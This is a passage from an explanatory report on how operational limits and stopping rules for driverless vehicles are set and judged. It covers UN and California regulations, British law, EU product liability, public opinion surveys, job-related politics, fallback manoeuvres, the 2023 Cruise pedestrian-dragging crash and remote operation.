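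Unlike Regulation 157, the template sets no quantitative performance requirements, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). It requires, for instance, that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision". Manufacturers describe their own operational design domain, and authorities then examine the argument that the system is safe there. Draft guidance goes further by letting manufacturers choose how to define the competent and careful driver, for example from crash data or from a model of good driving behaviour. No approach counts as better in advance, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*. Two companies with equally good cars could therefore defend different stopping points.

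This flexibility makes sense for rules that must cover both a campus shuttle and a motorway lorry, and a fixed figure can go out of date quickly, as 60 km/h did. But approval then depends on how well an authority can judge a long argument written by the company seeking it. The text also has gaps. In September 2026 Britain listed requirements in Regulation 185 that have no matching provision for assessing them, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *GRVA Workshop on ADS Implementation Kick-off Meeting* (2026).

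Numbers may return through the monitoring of cars already on the road. In October 2026, the European Commission presented research on which measurements best separate crashes from normal driving, using data on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 and time to collision 0.832, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Given a random crash and a random stretch of normal driving, researchers could use distance to pick out the crash about 88% of the time. This is useful for spotting a fleet that is getting worse, but a trigger that relied on distance alone would make many errors.

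The regulation also guards against too much caution by prohibiting automated vehicles from unreasonably disrupting traffic. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), Britain proposed guidance in April 2026 clarifying that ordinary interactions, such as joining from an on-ramp or slowing for a traffic light, are still acceptable. A needless stop in a live lane could presumably breach this provision, but a company does not breach it by keeping its cars in the depot.

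The 1998 agreement lets governments keep stricter rules, and China told the other delegates that its national regulation builds on the UN draft with additional and more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). If a country takes the UN text as the minimum and adds its own margin, the margins multiply as in the example above.

### California's rules of April 2026

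California kept "unreasonable risk" as the general test and added several numerical requirements. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) announced the rules on 28 April 2026 in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. A manufacturer must test with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply to run a commercial service. Each phase requires 50,000 miles of testing for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. The manufacturer must also submit a safety case for its hardware, software and operations.

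The required mileage is too small to prove that an autonomous car is safer than a human driver. If a car drives n miles without a given type of crash, its rate for that type is below about 3/n per mile, with 95% confidence. For 50,000 miles, that limit is about one crash per 17,000 miles. American roads have about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so a manufacturer would need about 250 million miles without a death to show that its cars have a lower death rate. The required mileage can expose a plainly unfit system, but any further assurance depends on the safety case and the DMV's judgement of it.

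The figures for emergencies are easier to justify because officials can time the responses. Companies must answer a call from first responders within 30 seconds. Local emergency officials can close an area to driverless vehicles by electronic message, and the manufacturer then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave. The cars need more time to drive out, and no others may enter until the incident is over.

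Police can send a manufacturer a notice of noncompliance when one of its autonomous cars commits a moving violation. According to Covington, this power began on 1 July 2026, and the manufacturer has 72 hours to respond.

The DMV can now also restrict a company's fleet size, locations, speed or operation in certain weather without suspending its permit, as it did when it barred Waymo from freeways. Such partial restrictions lower F, the cost of intervening needlessly in the cost-ratio rule. A regulator that can only shut down a whole service will probably wait for strong evidence, while one that can bar vehicles from a single type of road can act on weaker evidence. Restrictions will therefore probably be more frequent, but each will remove less service.

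Loosening a limit takes longer. A manufacturer needs a permit modification for any of seven kinds of change, including a change to the days its cars operate, and Covington warns that a modification brings further mileage, safety-case and paperwork requirements. A company might therefore keep a limit that its engineers no longer think necessary. It might also apply at the start for wider limits than it needs, which would defeat some of the purpose of having limits.

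Companies now have to report hard braking, immobilised vehicles, system failures and miles travelled. These reports should reveal some unnecessary stops, which could help regulators see how much usefulness is lost when vehicles stop. They will not include rides that a company never offered.

### The careful and competent driver in British law

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles under which authorised vehicles will be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and roads will be safer than they would be without such vehicles. To count as self-driving, a vehicle must be able to travel safely and legally. The Act defines "safely" as to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" as with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. It contains no speeds or distances. In 2025 the government said it aimed to put the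 Act fully into effect in the second half of 2027.

The wording is almost the same as the UN's, and in both cases the result depends heavily on which human drivers the system is compared with. Drivers overall include people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. Suppose careful and competent drivers have 60 serious crashes over a distance in which drivers overall have 100. An automated system with 80 would prevent a fifth of the crashes if it replaced a typical mix of drivers, but it would fail the legal test, which compares it with careful and competent drivers.

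This is the main argument for a lower bar, but the system might not replace a typical mix. If its customers would otherwise have driven carefully or taken a bus, 80 crashes would be an increase. The Act's requirement that the roads become safer overall addresses this problem directly, but it is harder to measure because it needs an estimate of how people would otherwise have travelled.

A system can also fall short of a human benchmark by being too cautious. A careful driver slows down in rain but does not stop in the middle of a motorway lane, as an automated vehicle might when a sensor reading is uncertain. But careful drivers also stay at home in a bad storm, so the benchmark gives an operator little reason to offer more service during one.

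### Does liability reward caution?

Regulators approve a system's limits in advance, and courts decide who pays if it causes an accident. The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for harm caused by a defect even if they weren't negligent. Injured people still have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but a court can order the company to disclose evidence. The court can also presume a defect if the product broke mandatory safety requirements or obviously malfunctioned.

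Several features of the directive favour early stops. If a product's whole purpose is to prevent damage, courts must take into account any failure to do so, so if a separate safety device failed to trip, that would be strong evidence of a defect. Staying within a legal limit is not a general defence, which gives manufacturers a reason to add a margin of their own. A manufacturer whose car crashes at 125 km/h, for example, cannot escape liability just because Regulation 157 allows 130. Manufacturers also remain responsible for safety updates within their control, and when a new hazard is discovered, the quickest update may be a tighter limit.

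The directive covers death, injury, property damage and data loss, but not purely financial losses, such as a day's wages lost because a taxi never came. Nor can anyone realistically sue over a crash that happened because the driverless taxis were off the road and a tired person drove home instead. The people harmed by an unnecessary limit are usually impossible to identify, unlike those harmed when a system fails to shut down when it should, who can hire lawyers.

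Manufacturers of driverless cars can't assume that a court will regard every stop as safe, because they can also be liable for a dangerous one. A car that brakes for no reason on a motorway and injures the people behind it may be as defective as one that fails to brake. American owners have brought class actions against Honda and Nissan over automatic emergency brakes that they say activate with nothing in the way.

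How far this corrects the bias depends on which losses a false trip causes. In the earlier example, the taxi company loses 1 from a false trip, other people lose 9, and M is 1,000. Suppose 3 of the 9 are injuries and damage from rear-end crashes and 6 are delays. If the company must pay for the crashes, its own F rises from 1 to 4, and its threshold for stopping rises from 0.1% to about 0.4%. The right threshold, which counts everybody's losses, is about 1%. If courts make the drivers who hit the taxi from behind pay for half of the crash losses, as they may well do, the company's F is only 2.5 and its threshold about 0.25%.

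Liability therefore gives the company a reason to avoid stopping in moving traffic and to spend money on a better fallback. It gives the company much less reason to relax limits that keep cars from setting out, because a taxi parked in a depot can't cause a rear-end crash.

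## How public opinion and politics tighten or loosen limits

Officials who set limits answer to the public, and most people want driverless cars to be much safer than human drivers. Officials also hear from taxi drivers who fear for their jobs and from companies that want bigger fleets, so a limit can be tighter or looser than safety alone would justify.

### How safe people want machines to be

For *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) surveyed 499 people in China. Each respondent considered either human-driven or self-driving vehicles and rated a series of risks, such as one road death a year for every 10,000 people, on a four-step scale from "never accept" to "fully accept". No one was asked how many times safer self-driving vehicles should be. The researchers fitted a curve to the share of people who accepted each level of risk and estimated that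 half of the respondents would accept about 2.1 deaths a year per million people from human driving, but only 0.5 from self-driving.

Respondents wanted self-driving to be 4.7 times as safe as human driving, averaged over acceptance rates from 30% to 80%. In *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, Liu, Wang and Vincent repeated the survey with 549 people in South Korea and got 5.5. Respondents usually wanted a smaller improvement for less serious harms, such as injuries, for which the figure was 4.0 in South Korea and 2.4 in China.

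The ratio is more believable than the death rates it is based on, because people evidently put up with far more risk than they call acceptable. The World Health Organization put China's actual road deaths at 188 per million people a year, about 90 times the rate that half of the respondents said they would accept from human drivers.

In a follow-up, 120 young Koreans considered a self-driving taxi described as five times as safe as the average driver. They gave its risk the same acceptability rating that another group had given an ordinary taxi's (4.6 out of 10), though they still reported more fear. Liu and colleagues didn't test a taxi two or three times as safe, so a smaller safety advantage may be enough.

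In the first survey of *How safe is safe enough?* (2021), Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan asked 1,745 Americans how safe a car ride would have to be before they would accept it. Respondents set their minimum on a slider from 0, meaning as many accidents as the average driver has, to 100, meaning none. Half answered for a self-driving car and half for an Uber or Lyft driver with a known safety record. Only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver, although many respondents may have misread the scale as a ranking among drivers.

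One likely reason is that people overrate their own driving. The median respondent believed that 66% of accidents would be avoided if everyone drove as they did, so a car 10% safer than average seemed less safe than driving themselves. Another is algorithm aversion, the tendency to demand more of a machine than of a person with the same record. In a third study, with 1,925 people, participants on average wanted a human driver to be safer than 68% of drivers and a self-driving car to be safer than 79%.

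That study also included an experiment to separate the two reasons. Half of the participants first learned that most people think they drive better than average. They lowered their own ranking from the 73rd percentile to the 61st and demanded less of human drivers, but their demands on self-driving cars hardly changed. Overconfidence is therefore probably not the main reason people demand so much of machines, and telling them about it is unlikely to lower those demands.

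### Opinion in 2026

The early surveys were about cars that almost nobody had used. By February 2026, 5% of Americans said they had ridden in a driverless car, according to a Pew Research Center analysis of 5,119 adults (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*). Most adults (71%) said they would be uncomfortable riding in one. Among those who had already ridden in one, 40% said they would be extremely or very comfortable, compared with 5% of everyone else.

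A larger survey of 8,567 adults, reported by Batur and Pendyala in *America meets the self-driving car*, found a similar gap. In it, 72% of past riders said they would be comfortable riding alone, against 21% of other people. Some of this gap may exist because confident people try new services first. Three in four Americans think communities should have a say in how AI is used in transport, but past riders were no less likely than others to think so. Companies may therefore not be able to reduce demand for oversight by getting more people to try their cars.

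These polls don't retest the figure of four to five times, because the pollsters asked about comfort and rules rather than how safe the cars must be. They found that many people don't believe the cars are safe. In YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026), a May survey of 1,112 adults, 65% thought a car driven by an average person was currently safer to ride in than a driverless one, and 7% thought the driverless car was safer.

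Waymo told San Francisco officials in 2026 that its cars have 88% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death there than human drivers do, according to The Voice of San Francisco. That would make them about eight times as safe (1 / 0.12 = 8.3), far more than the Chinese and Korean respondents asked for. But even if the company's figure is right, it won't ease the pressure for tighter limits while most people believe the opposite. Some people may never be persuaded, since 26% of the 2,081 Americans surveyed in March 2026 would not consider a robotaxi under any circumstances, according to hi-tech.ua's *Robotaxis still not mainstream*.

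### The asymmetry of blame

Crashes have identifiable victims and are often filmed, so they are more visible than rides a company never offered. Suppose a driverless fleet replaces human drivers who would have had 100 serious crashes a year, and is five times as safe. It will have 20 crashes, each of which may make the news, and nobody can identify the people who were spared the other 80. If the fleet grows tenfold, it will have 200 crashes a year and the cars will seem to be getting more dangerous, though the rate per mile hasn't changed. An official who allowed the expansion can expect to be blamed for those crashes and to get little credit for the 800 that were prevented.

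About 37,000 people died on American roads in 2018. According to Shariff and colleagues, none of the other deaths received nearly as much attention as a fatal crash of a self-driving Uber in Arizona. In polls by the American Automobile Association, the share of Americans too afraid to ride in a self-driving car rose from 63% in late 2017 to 73% in April 2018.

People also seem to resent harm from a product that is supposed to protect them. Shariff and colleagues describe an experiment by Koehler and Gershoff (2003) in which participants preferred a vaccine with a 2% chance of not working to one with a 1% chance of not working and a 0.01% chance of causing harm itself. If the harms are equally serious, participants accepted nearly twice the risk to avoid being harmed by the vaccine. A company that promotes its cars as preventing crashes may provoke the same reaction when one of them crashes.

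The evidence on blame is mixed. Liu, Wang and Vincent cite one study in which people judged a crash more severe when it involved a self-driving vehicle. They also cite a study by Awad and colleagues in which people blamed human drivers more than their automated cars when both made mistakes.

Stops can also attract blame if people can film them. San Francisco's supervisors, the city's legislators, watched a compilation of social media clips of Waymos blocking intersections during the power cut of December 2025. Bangkok Post's *Baidu robotaxis draw complaints from human drivers* reports that residents of Wuhan, China, filed more than 300 complaints about driverless taxis, alleging that they reacted too slowly to traffic lights. But such complaints do little to limit caution. Only 13% of YouGov's respondents named overly cautious driving as a disadvantage of driverless taxis, while 59% named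 technical malfunctions.

### The case for a higher standard

The public's demand is at least partly reasonable, because a software fault can affect every car that runs the software, while a human driver's mistake affects one car. Suppose each of 1,000 cars has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking down on a given day. If the breakdowns are independent, about one car fails a day, and the chance of ten or more failing on the same day is about 1 in 9 million. If they all come from a shared fault, all 1,000 cars stop together about once every three years, and none fail on other days. The average is the same in both cases, but a city that can easily tow one car a day cannot tow 1,000 at once.

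This has already happened on a smaller scale, when more than 100 driverless taxis stalled in Wuhan in March 2026. Bilal Mahmood, a San Francisco supervisor, called driverless fleets "a unique, and potentially unprecedented vulnerability" for the city's transport and emergency services. His concern supports a cap on fleet size, or a rule against updating every car on the same day, more directly than it supports making each car five times as safe, because a fleet with an excellent average record can still fail all at once. But shared software also lets a company correct a fault in every car, which nobody can do with human drivers.

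Another argument is about consent. A passenger chooses to get into a driverless taxi, but a cyclist next to it has no choice, and the city may have none either. Mahmood complained that San Francisco cannot regulate Waymo because the state does. But cyclists never agreed to share the road with drunk drivers either. A lack of consent also cannot explain the results of Shariff and colleagues, who asked about rides that people were free to refuse. It may explain part of the Chinese result, because Liu, Yang and Xu told the self-driving group that such vehicles would handle daily transport in future.

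A large safety advantage also protects against uncertainty. The smaller the improvement over human drivers, the more miles a company needs to prove it. On limited evidence, a car that seems 10% safer than the average driver may be more dangerous, while one that seems five times as safe probably isn't. On this view, the public's demand that cars be several times safer than human drivers is a margin for error, which could shrink as evidence accumulates.

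### Jobs and protests

Concern about jobs, as well as safety, can lead people to seek limits on autonomous vehicles. By mid-2024, the Chinese technology company Baidu was running more than 500 driverless taxis in Wuhan under the name Apollo Go. A local taxi firm complained in a letter that 4 of its 159 taxis had stopped operating since April because of falling income, and drivers petitioned the city's transport authority to restrict the service. Beijing took no public position on the outcry at first, according to MLex's *China's robotaxi ambitions prompt soul searching on job losses in Wuhan* (2024).

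The drivers' fears mattered politically because driving had become a last resort for people who had lost other work. In August 2024, Wu and Wang reported in *China's drivers fret as robotaxis pick up pace* that China had 7 million registered ride-hailing drivers, up from 4.4 million two years earlier. Economists told Wu and Wang that the government might slow the robotaxi rollout.

In late 2024, Chinese regulators froze new approvals for several months "to calm public sentiment" and resumed them in early 2025, according to The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*. The article, a Bloomberg report published more than a year after the freeze, cites no official order, so the motive is plausible but not documented.

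In San Francisco, unions including the Teamsters and a local branch of the Service Employees International Union (SEIU) rallied outside City Hall before the hearing on Waymo's stalled cars. Public comment at the hearing was almost entirely about jobs, although supervisors had asked speakers to keep to the subject. The SEIU branch's president, Theresa Rutherford, raised concerns about both obstructed emergency services and drivers losing their livelihoods. In YouGov's survey, 59% of Americans named job losses as a disadvantage of driverless taxis, the same share as named malfunctions.

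The unions have an interest in protecting jobs, but their safety complaint can still be valid. During the power cut, a member of the city's emergency staff spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo. California's 30-second rule for such calls directly addresses that delay and has no effect on taxi drivers' incomes.

Politics can also limit a service without any action by an authority, however well the vehicles drive. Gioino (2026) reports in *“萝卜快跑”大规模故障后,自动驾驶牌照被曝暂停发放* that during protests against immigration enforcement in Los Angeles in June 2025, people smashed, painted or burned at least six Waymos, which they regarded as symbols of state surveillance. Waymo suspended its service downtown and did so again during later protests.

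### Pressure to loosen limits

Governments that want a successful home industry push to loosen limits. Wu and Wang report that Chinese authorities approved tests to support economic goals, and that President Xi Jinping's 2023 call for "new productive forces" set off competition between regions. By August 2024, at least 19 Chinese cities were testing driverless taxis or buses. Hubei Daily described laws on automated vehicles as a way for countries to get ahead in the industry, and reported that the British government said its Automated Vehicles Act would release up to £42 billion of the industry's potential.

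Rivalry between countries can also tighten limits on foreign cars. Wu and Wang reported, citing people briefed on the plan, that the White House was preparing in 2024 to ban vehicles with Chinese-developed driving systems.

Pressure from investors gives companies a reason to want looser limits. One securities firm estimated that Apollo Go was losing almost $11,000 a year on each car in Wuhan, but could make nearly $16,000 with a cheaper model. Baidu planned to double its fleet there to 1,000 cars and break even by the end of 2024, plans that a permit freeze would obstruct. Baidu's shares fell 3.9% after news of another permit freeze in April 2026, according to Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026). Investors react to a stricter limit within hours, but any reduction in crashes may take months to appear in the data.

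Pressure from companies to loosen limits is sometimes useful, because people who would benefit from a service that doesn't exist yet rarely organise, and a company may be the only one arguing for them. But the company will argue for the rides that make money, and it has less reason to mention the problems they cause for other road users.

### Telling a safety limit from another kind

Officials can cite safety to justify a limit that protects jobs, and a company can dismiss a sensible limit as politics. The restart condition is often the best evidence of a limit's purpose. A company should be able to get a safety limit lifted by showing that the hazard is gone, but a limit meant to protect drivers' incomes would remain even if the cars never crashed.

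The scope of a limit is another clue. A regulator who believes that cars have a dangerous defect should restrict the ones already on the road. A freeze on new permits leaves those cars running and mainly prevents growth, which is what worried taxi drivers would ask for. But a cautious regulator who wants more data before the fleet expands might also choose a freeze, so scope alone is weak evidence. It helps to check whether officials recorded the hazard before they acted and whether they treat other vehicles with the same hazard the same way.

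By these tests, the 2024 Wuhan freeze looks like a limit meant to protect jobs. It followed protests over work, and the report on it mentions no safety condition for lifting it. The 2026 freeze is harder to classify. It followed the mass stoppage and ended after an industry-wide safety review, but neither the government nor Baidu has published what caused the stoppage, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the review solved the problem or the government just wanted to resume competing with the United States.

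Protecting jobs can be a legitimate reason to deploy autonomous systems slowly. Tang Yao, an economist at Peking University, told Wu and Wang that the pace of job losses should be balanced against the creation of new jobs. If officials say openly that a limit is meant to protect jobs, people can compare it with alternatives such as paying drivers to retrain. If they call it a safety limit, manufacturers may add their own safety margin on top of it.

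## What a driverless vehicle does when a trigger fires

A driverless vehicle that reaches any operational limit in traffic has to stop somewhere. This fallback still requires driving, which the vehicle may have to do with a broken sensor or in weather it wasn't built for.

UN Regulation 157 sets out the manoeuvre in unusual detail, including a request to the person in the driver's seat, which an empty taxi would skip. The amended text (United Nations, *UN Regulation No. 157*, 2023) has applied since January 2023. GlobalAutoRegs lists four later supplements up to December 2025 and describes none of them as changing the waiting time or the braking rate.

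### From the trigger to a standstill

The system has to check itself continuously for faults and recognise every situation in which it must hand back control. Some of these situations are known in advance, such as a motorway exit, while others are likely but unpredictable, such as roadworks, bad weather or a load falling off a lorry. The driver can also trigger a handover by unbuckling the seat belt or leaving the seat for more than a second. The system also needs at least two signs in the last 30 seconds that the driver is available, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement. Otherwise it gives a warning and, after at most 15 seconds, asks the driver to take over.

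The request for the driver to take over combines a visual signal with a sound or vibration, and anything the driver was watching on the car's screens switches off. The warning has to become stronger within four seconds. Meanwhile the system keeps driving. It may slow down but normally shouldn't stop. The driver can take over by holding the steering wheel while looking at the road or the mirrors.

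If the driver doesn't respond, the system waits at least 10 seconds after the request before beginning the stopping manoeuvre. After a severe failure, such as a loss of power, it may begin at once.

The vehicle then has to choose where to stop. Under the regulation, this should be the place that reduces risk the most in the circumstances, which could be a hard shoulder, the slowest lane or the car's current lane. A car that can't change lanes by itself stops in its current lane, so it isn't allowed to use the system above 60 km/h.

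If the car changes lanes, it normally waits three seconds first and uses its indicator instead of its hazard lights. It should not make a vehicle approaching from behind brake harder than 3.7 metres per second squared (m/s²), compared with 3 m/s² for an ordinary lane change. The regulation therefore allows slightly more disruption to other drivers when a car needs to get off the road. Even if the rear sensors detect no vehicle in the next lane, the system has to assume that a speeding car is just beyond their range.

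The car should normally brake at no more than 4 m/s², with its hazard lights on from the start. It may brake harder for a moment to rouse the driver, or after a severe failure. The braking distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the braking rate:

braking distance from 60 km/h = 16.7² / (2 × 4) ≈ 35 m

braking distance from 130 km/h = 36.1² / (2 × 4) ≈ 163 m

A car that holds its speed while it waits for the driver travels much further than that in total.

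| | From 60 km/h | From 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Distance during the 10-second wait | 167 m | 361 m |
| Braking distance | 35 m | 163 m |
| Total, to the nearest 10 m | 200 m | 520 m |
| Time spent braking | 4 seconds | 9 seconds |

When the system knows in advance where it must stop operating, it has to make the request early enough to stop the car before that point. At a steady 130 km/h, that means at least 520 m before a motorway exit. But the regulation requires sensors to detect an obstacle from only 150 m at that speed, so a car that relied on the gentle braking of this manoeuvre would hit it. The system has to brake harder, and anything above 5 m/s² counts as a separate emergency manoeuvre.

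Once the car has stopped, the system switches off, the hazard lights stay on, and the car does not move again without manual input. The driver can reactivate the system only after restarting the engine, although a 2025 supplement changed the wording of the engine-start provisions.

A driverless taxi has to request help remotely. Kröger and Brettin explain in *Automated vehicles* (2026) that EU rules require a manufacturer that relies on a remote operator to give that person a camera view of the vehicle's interior and surroundings. If the operator can't get the vehicle moving, a crew has to fetch it.

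### Why a stopped vehicle can still be in danger

A driver approaching a stationary car at 130 km/h who takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 147 m to stop. That is easy enough on a straight road in daylight, but around a bend or in fog the driver may not see the car in time. Kröger and Brettin consider a stop in a town less critical because the difference in speed is smaller and drivers are more used to stationary vehicles.

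Braking can also cause a crash. Brettin and colleagues describe an earlier simulation by some of the same researchers, in which a remotely driven car lost its connection on an urban road and braked in a straight line with another car behind it. The researchers varied how hard the first car braked and how quickly the following driver reacted. A rear-end crash was highly likely even when the first car braked no harder than a person would, though this result depends on what they assumed about the following driver.

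Once the car has stopped, the danger grows with time:

risk of a stop = chance of being hit per minute × minutes stopped

Suppose a stopped vehicle's chance of being hit is 1 in 10,000 per minute in a motorway lane and 1 in 100,000 per minute on the hard shoulder. Half an hour in the lane then carries the same risk as five hours on the shoulder, about 0.3%. A company can therefore make its stops safer by sending recovery crews sooner, as well as by choosing better places to stop.

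### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

A vehicle can also injure someone while moving to a better stopping place. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked hard but also hit her, then stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet (6 m). She survived with serious injuries.

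In its November 2023 recall report to NHTSA, Cruise attributed the second movement to its collision detection software. The software classified the impact as a side collision and commanded the car to pull out of traffic, when it should have stayed still. The recall covered 950 vehicles, and Cruise changed the software so that a car would stay still after a similar crash. The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated for Cruise and published its report in January 2024. The report came with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent, which found that the car had reached 7.7 mph while pulling over.

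Pulling over after a minor collision is usually sensible, because it clears the lane and protects the people in the car. But the car must first confirm that nobody is underneath it or in its way. The cost-ratio rule applies here with the choices reversed, because the car is already stationary and moving is the dangerous choice. If dragging a person is 1,000 times as bad as blocking a lane, the car should stay put whenever the chance that someone is underneath exceeds about 0.1%. After any contact with a pedestrian, the chance is likely to be far higher than that until somebody has checked.

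A rule that a car must not move after touching a pedestrian would have prevented the dragging. It would also leave cars standing in traffic after harmless contacts, such as a passer-by slapping the bonnet, until a remote operator had checked the cameras. Those delays seem acceptable, given how serious it is to drag someone.

### Does the minimal risk condition need a floor?

A stop in the middle of a junction can meet SAE International's definition of a minimal risk condition if driving on would have been worse. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith writes that he has pushed for four years to add a minimum standard that a stop must meet to qualify. He repeated the call after Waymo's cars blocked lanes and junctions during San Francisco's blackout of December 2025.

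Smith's argument depends on the rule that a Level 4 system, unlike a Level 3 one, must reach a minimal risk condition without human help. He says a car waiting for remote assistance belongs at Level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches that condition, but Level 3 is arguably the right label if it simply pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not. Without a minimum standard, a company could program its cars to brake wherever they encounter a situation they can't handle and still claim Level 4, since almost any car can do that.

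Deciding what would meet the minimum standard is harder. A ban on stopping in a traffic lane would be easy to check, but vehicles couldn't always comply. A car that has lost all power can't reach the shoulder, even with a human driver, and some streets have no free space at the side.

Smith's comparison with a human driver handles breakdowns better. People stop in a lane when their car breaks down, but rarely just because they are unsure what to do next. By that standard, stopping in a lane would be acceptable for a driverless car with a dead battery, but not for one that stopped because of a dark traffic light. The comparison would not settle every case, because a human driver can also get out, wave at traffic or push the car.

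Kröger and Brettin cite a third approach, by Gyllenhammar and colleagues, who judge a stopped state by how often vehicles end up in it, how dangerous the position is and how quickly someone resolves it. This allows for an occasional bad stop in an otherwise reliable fleet. Regulators could apply it to a company's yearly record, but crashes into stopped driverless cars are rare, so the risk of each position would be uncertain for years. The approach also doesn't determine whether a particular car may stop in a particular place. A workable minimum standard would probably need both a ban on stopping in a live lane when the car can continue to a safer place and a limit on the total risk from the remaining stops.

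In April 2026, SAE International proposed a change to the reporting requirements in the new UN rules on automated driving, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). SAE pointed out that manufacturers must report when a vehicle needs to reach the stopped state and fails to, but not when it reaches that state in an unsafe place, and that the rules don't define an unsafe place. A company's reports could therefore look good even if its cars regularly stopped on level crossings.

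According to GlobalAutoRegs, the drafters replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition" in one table in May 2026. Smith calls the possible use of "mitigated" in the SAE definition unfortunate. The word describes what a stop achieves more accurately than "minimal", but it also sets a lower standard, because almost any stop mitigates some risk.

### When the remote driver loses the connection

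A company can avoid many stops by having a person drive the vehicle remotely when its automated system reaches a limit. Brettin and colleagues examine what happens if the connection then fails. In their main example, an automated vehicle comes to roadworks outside its operational design domain, and a remote driver steers it through. If the connection drops halfway, the vehicle has to stop by itself among workers and other traffic, in conditions its system was not designed to handle. It might hit someone or brake so hard that the car behind runs into it.

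One common answer is to measure network quality and send remotely driven vehicles only where the signal is good. Brettin and colleagues reply that a manufacturer can't guarantee a connection, because it doesn't control the phone masts or the number of people using them. Other researchers propose that the vehicle always keep enough clear road ahead to brake. This protects people in front of it, but not those in a car close behind.

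Brettin and colleagues would instead allow remote driving only where the vehicle can carry out its own stopping manoeuvre without a connection. They suggest a separate onboard system for this manoeuvre, which could work in more conditions than the main system because it only has to bring the vehicle to rest.

They illustrate the rule with a motorway where vehicles may drive at up to 80 km/h. The automated system can drive there in dry weather. In rain, a remote driver can take over, because the vehicle is still able to stop by itself. Neither arrangement works in snow. An authority could allow the service in summer, when the vehicle would have time to stop if it unexpectedly began to snow, and refuse it in winter.

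Under this rule, a dropped connection is an inconvenience the vehicle can handle. But remote driving can no longer extend the service to every place where the automation fails. Brettin and colleagues also concede that the stopping system would count as Level 4, because no human is available to take over from it. Companies that hoped to avoid the difficulties of Level 4 by hiring remote drivers would still have to solve some of them. The researchers would consider exceptions for emergencies, such as rescuing people in a natural disaster.

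The argument is persuasive on its own terms, but nobody has tested the proposal. Brettin and colleagues haven't built the stopping system, and they don't estimate how many more places it could cover than the main system. One of them works for Vay, which develops remotely driven vehicles and would benefit if regulators worried less about the connections to its vehicles.

### Leaving the stopped state

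Rules and research mostly cover the vehicle only until it stops. Kröger and Brettin, who considered only privately owned cars, found no detailed requirements for what should happen next. EU law allows a fully automated vehicle to leave the stopped state only after its own checks or a human operator has confirmed that the cause is gone. An international standard, ISO 23793-1, always requires a person to be involved. Neither covers a car that is partly broken but could still drive slowly to a safer place.

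The right action depends on why the car stopped. Kröger and Brettin list nearly 30 possible causes. Some are faults or sudden changes within the operational design domain, such as a failed sensor, flash ice or a passenger grabbing the controls. Others arise when the car reaches the edge of its domain, or when something happens that its designers never considered. A car that stopped for heavy rain may be able to drive on when the rain ends, while one with a failed power supply may need a tow truck.

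A remote operator has three options: return the car to traffic, leave it where it is, or "limp" it slowly to a better place. The choice can be put in the same terms as the risk of the stop. Moving is better when

chance of being hit per minute × minutes until recovery > risk of moving

Suppose a recovery crew needs 40 minutes and moving the car carries a 0.1% risk. Using the earlier figures, waiting in a motorway lane carries a 0.4% risk, so the operator should move the car. Waiting on the shoulder carries a 0.04% risk, so the car should stay there until the crew arrives. If the operator takes 10 minutes to understand the situation while the car is in the lane, that delay alone adds as much risk as moving the car would.

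In practice the operator won't know these numbers. Kröger and Brettin mention that during the move the connection may drop, a damaged car may swerve into a faster lane, and other drivers may not expect a stationary car to set off. The operator also relies mainly on the stranded car's own sensors, which may be the reason it stopped. After hours of watching a screen where little happens, the operator suddenly has to judge all this, perhaps for several cars at once.

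Countries divide the work between car and human differently. In Germany, the car proposes manoeuvres and the operator approves one. If the car requests an alternative, the operator suggests one, which the car carries out only if its system accepts it. Smith raises the possibility of a car rejecting every suggestion from its remote assistants. In Switzerland, a car that can't start moving again by itself needs a driver at the scene.

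To explore such cases, Kröger and Brettin held two brainstorming sessions with up to eight knowledgeable participants. They followed five of the causes through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a backup was available. In most cases the car could stop safely. In some it would have kept driving in violation of traffic rules or in conditions it wasn't designed for, which would be a missed trip. Many sequences ended with the car returning to traffic for a while with a partly defective system, under the operator's responsibility.

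An analysis based on five causes and a small group of experts can show that the problem is complicated, but not how often each outcome would occur. Kröger and Brettin say their ranking of risks is only illustrative. Companies that already run driverless fleets could provide better evidence by sharing their records of real stops.

### How a rule for safe stopping shrinks coverage

Kröger and Brettin go further than the rule for remote driving. They conclude that a car should perhaps not drive on a stretch of road where stopping would leave it in unacceptable danger and an operator could do nothing about it, even if the car can drive there well. A long bridge without a shoulder might be one example. They also mention a milder option, which is to let the car continue a little further before it stops, though a car with a serious fault may not get that far.

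Excluding a few roads can remove many journeys. Suppose 3% of one-kilometre stretches, scattered at random, have no acceptable stopping place. The chance that a 10 km journey avoids them all is 0.97^10, or about 74%, so closing these stretches to driverless cars would remove about 26% of such journeys. Detours would save some of them, and in a real city the bad stretches would be clustered. But if the only bridge across a river is closed to driverless cars, they can't make any journey that crosses the river.

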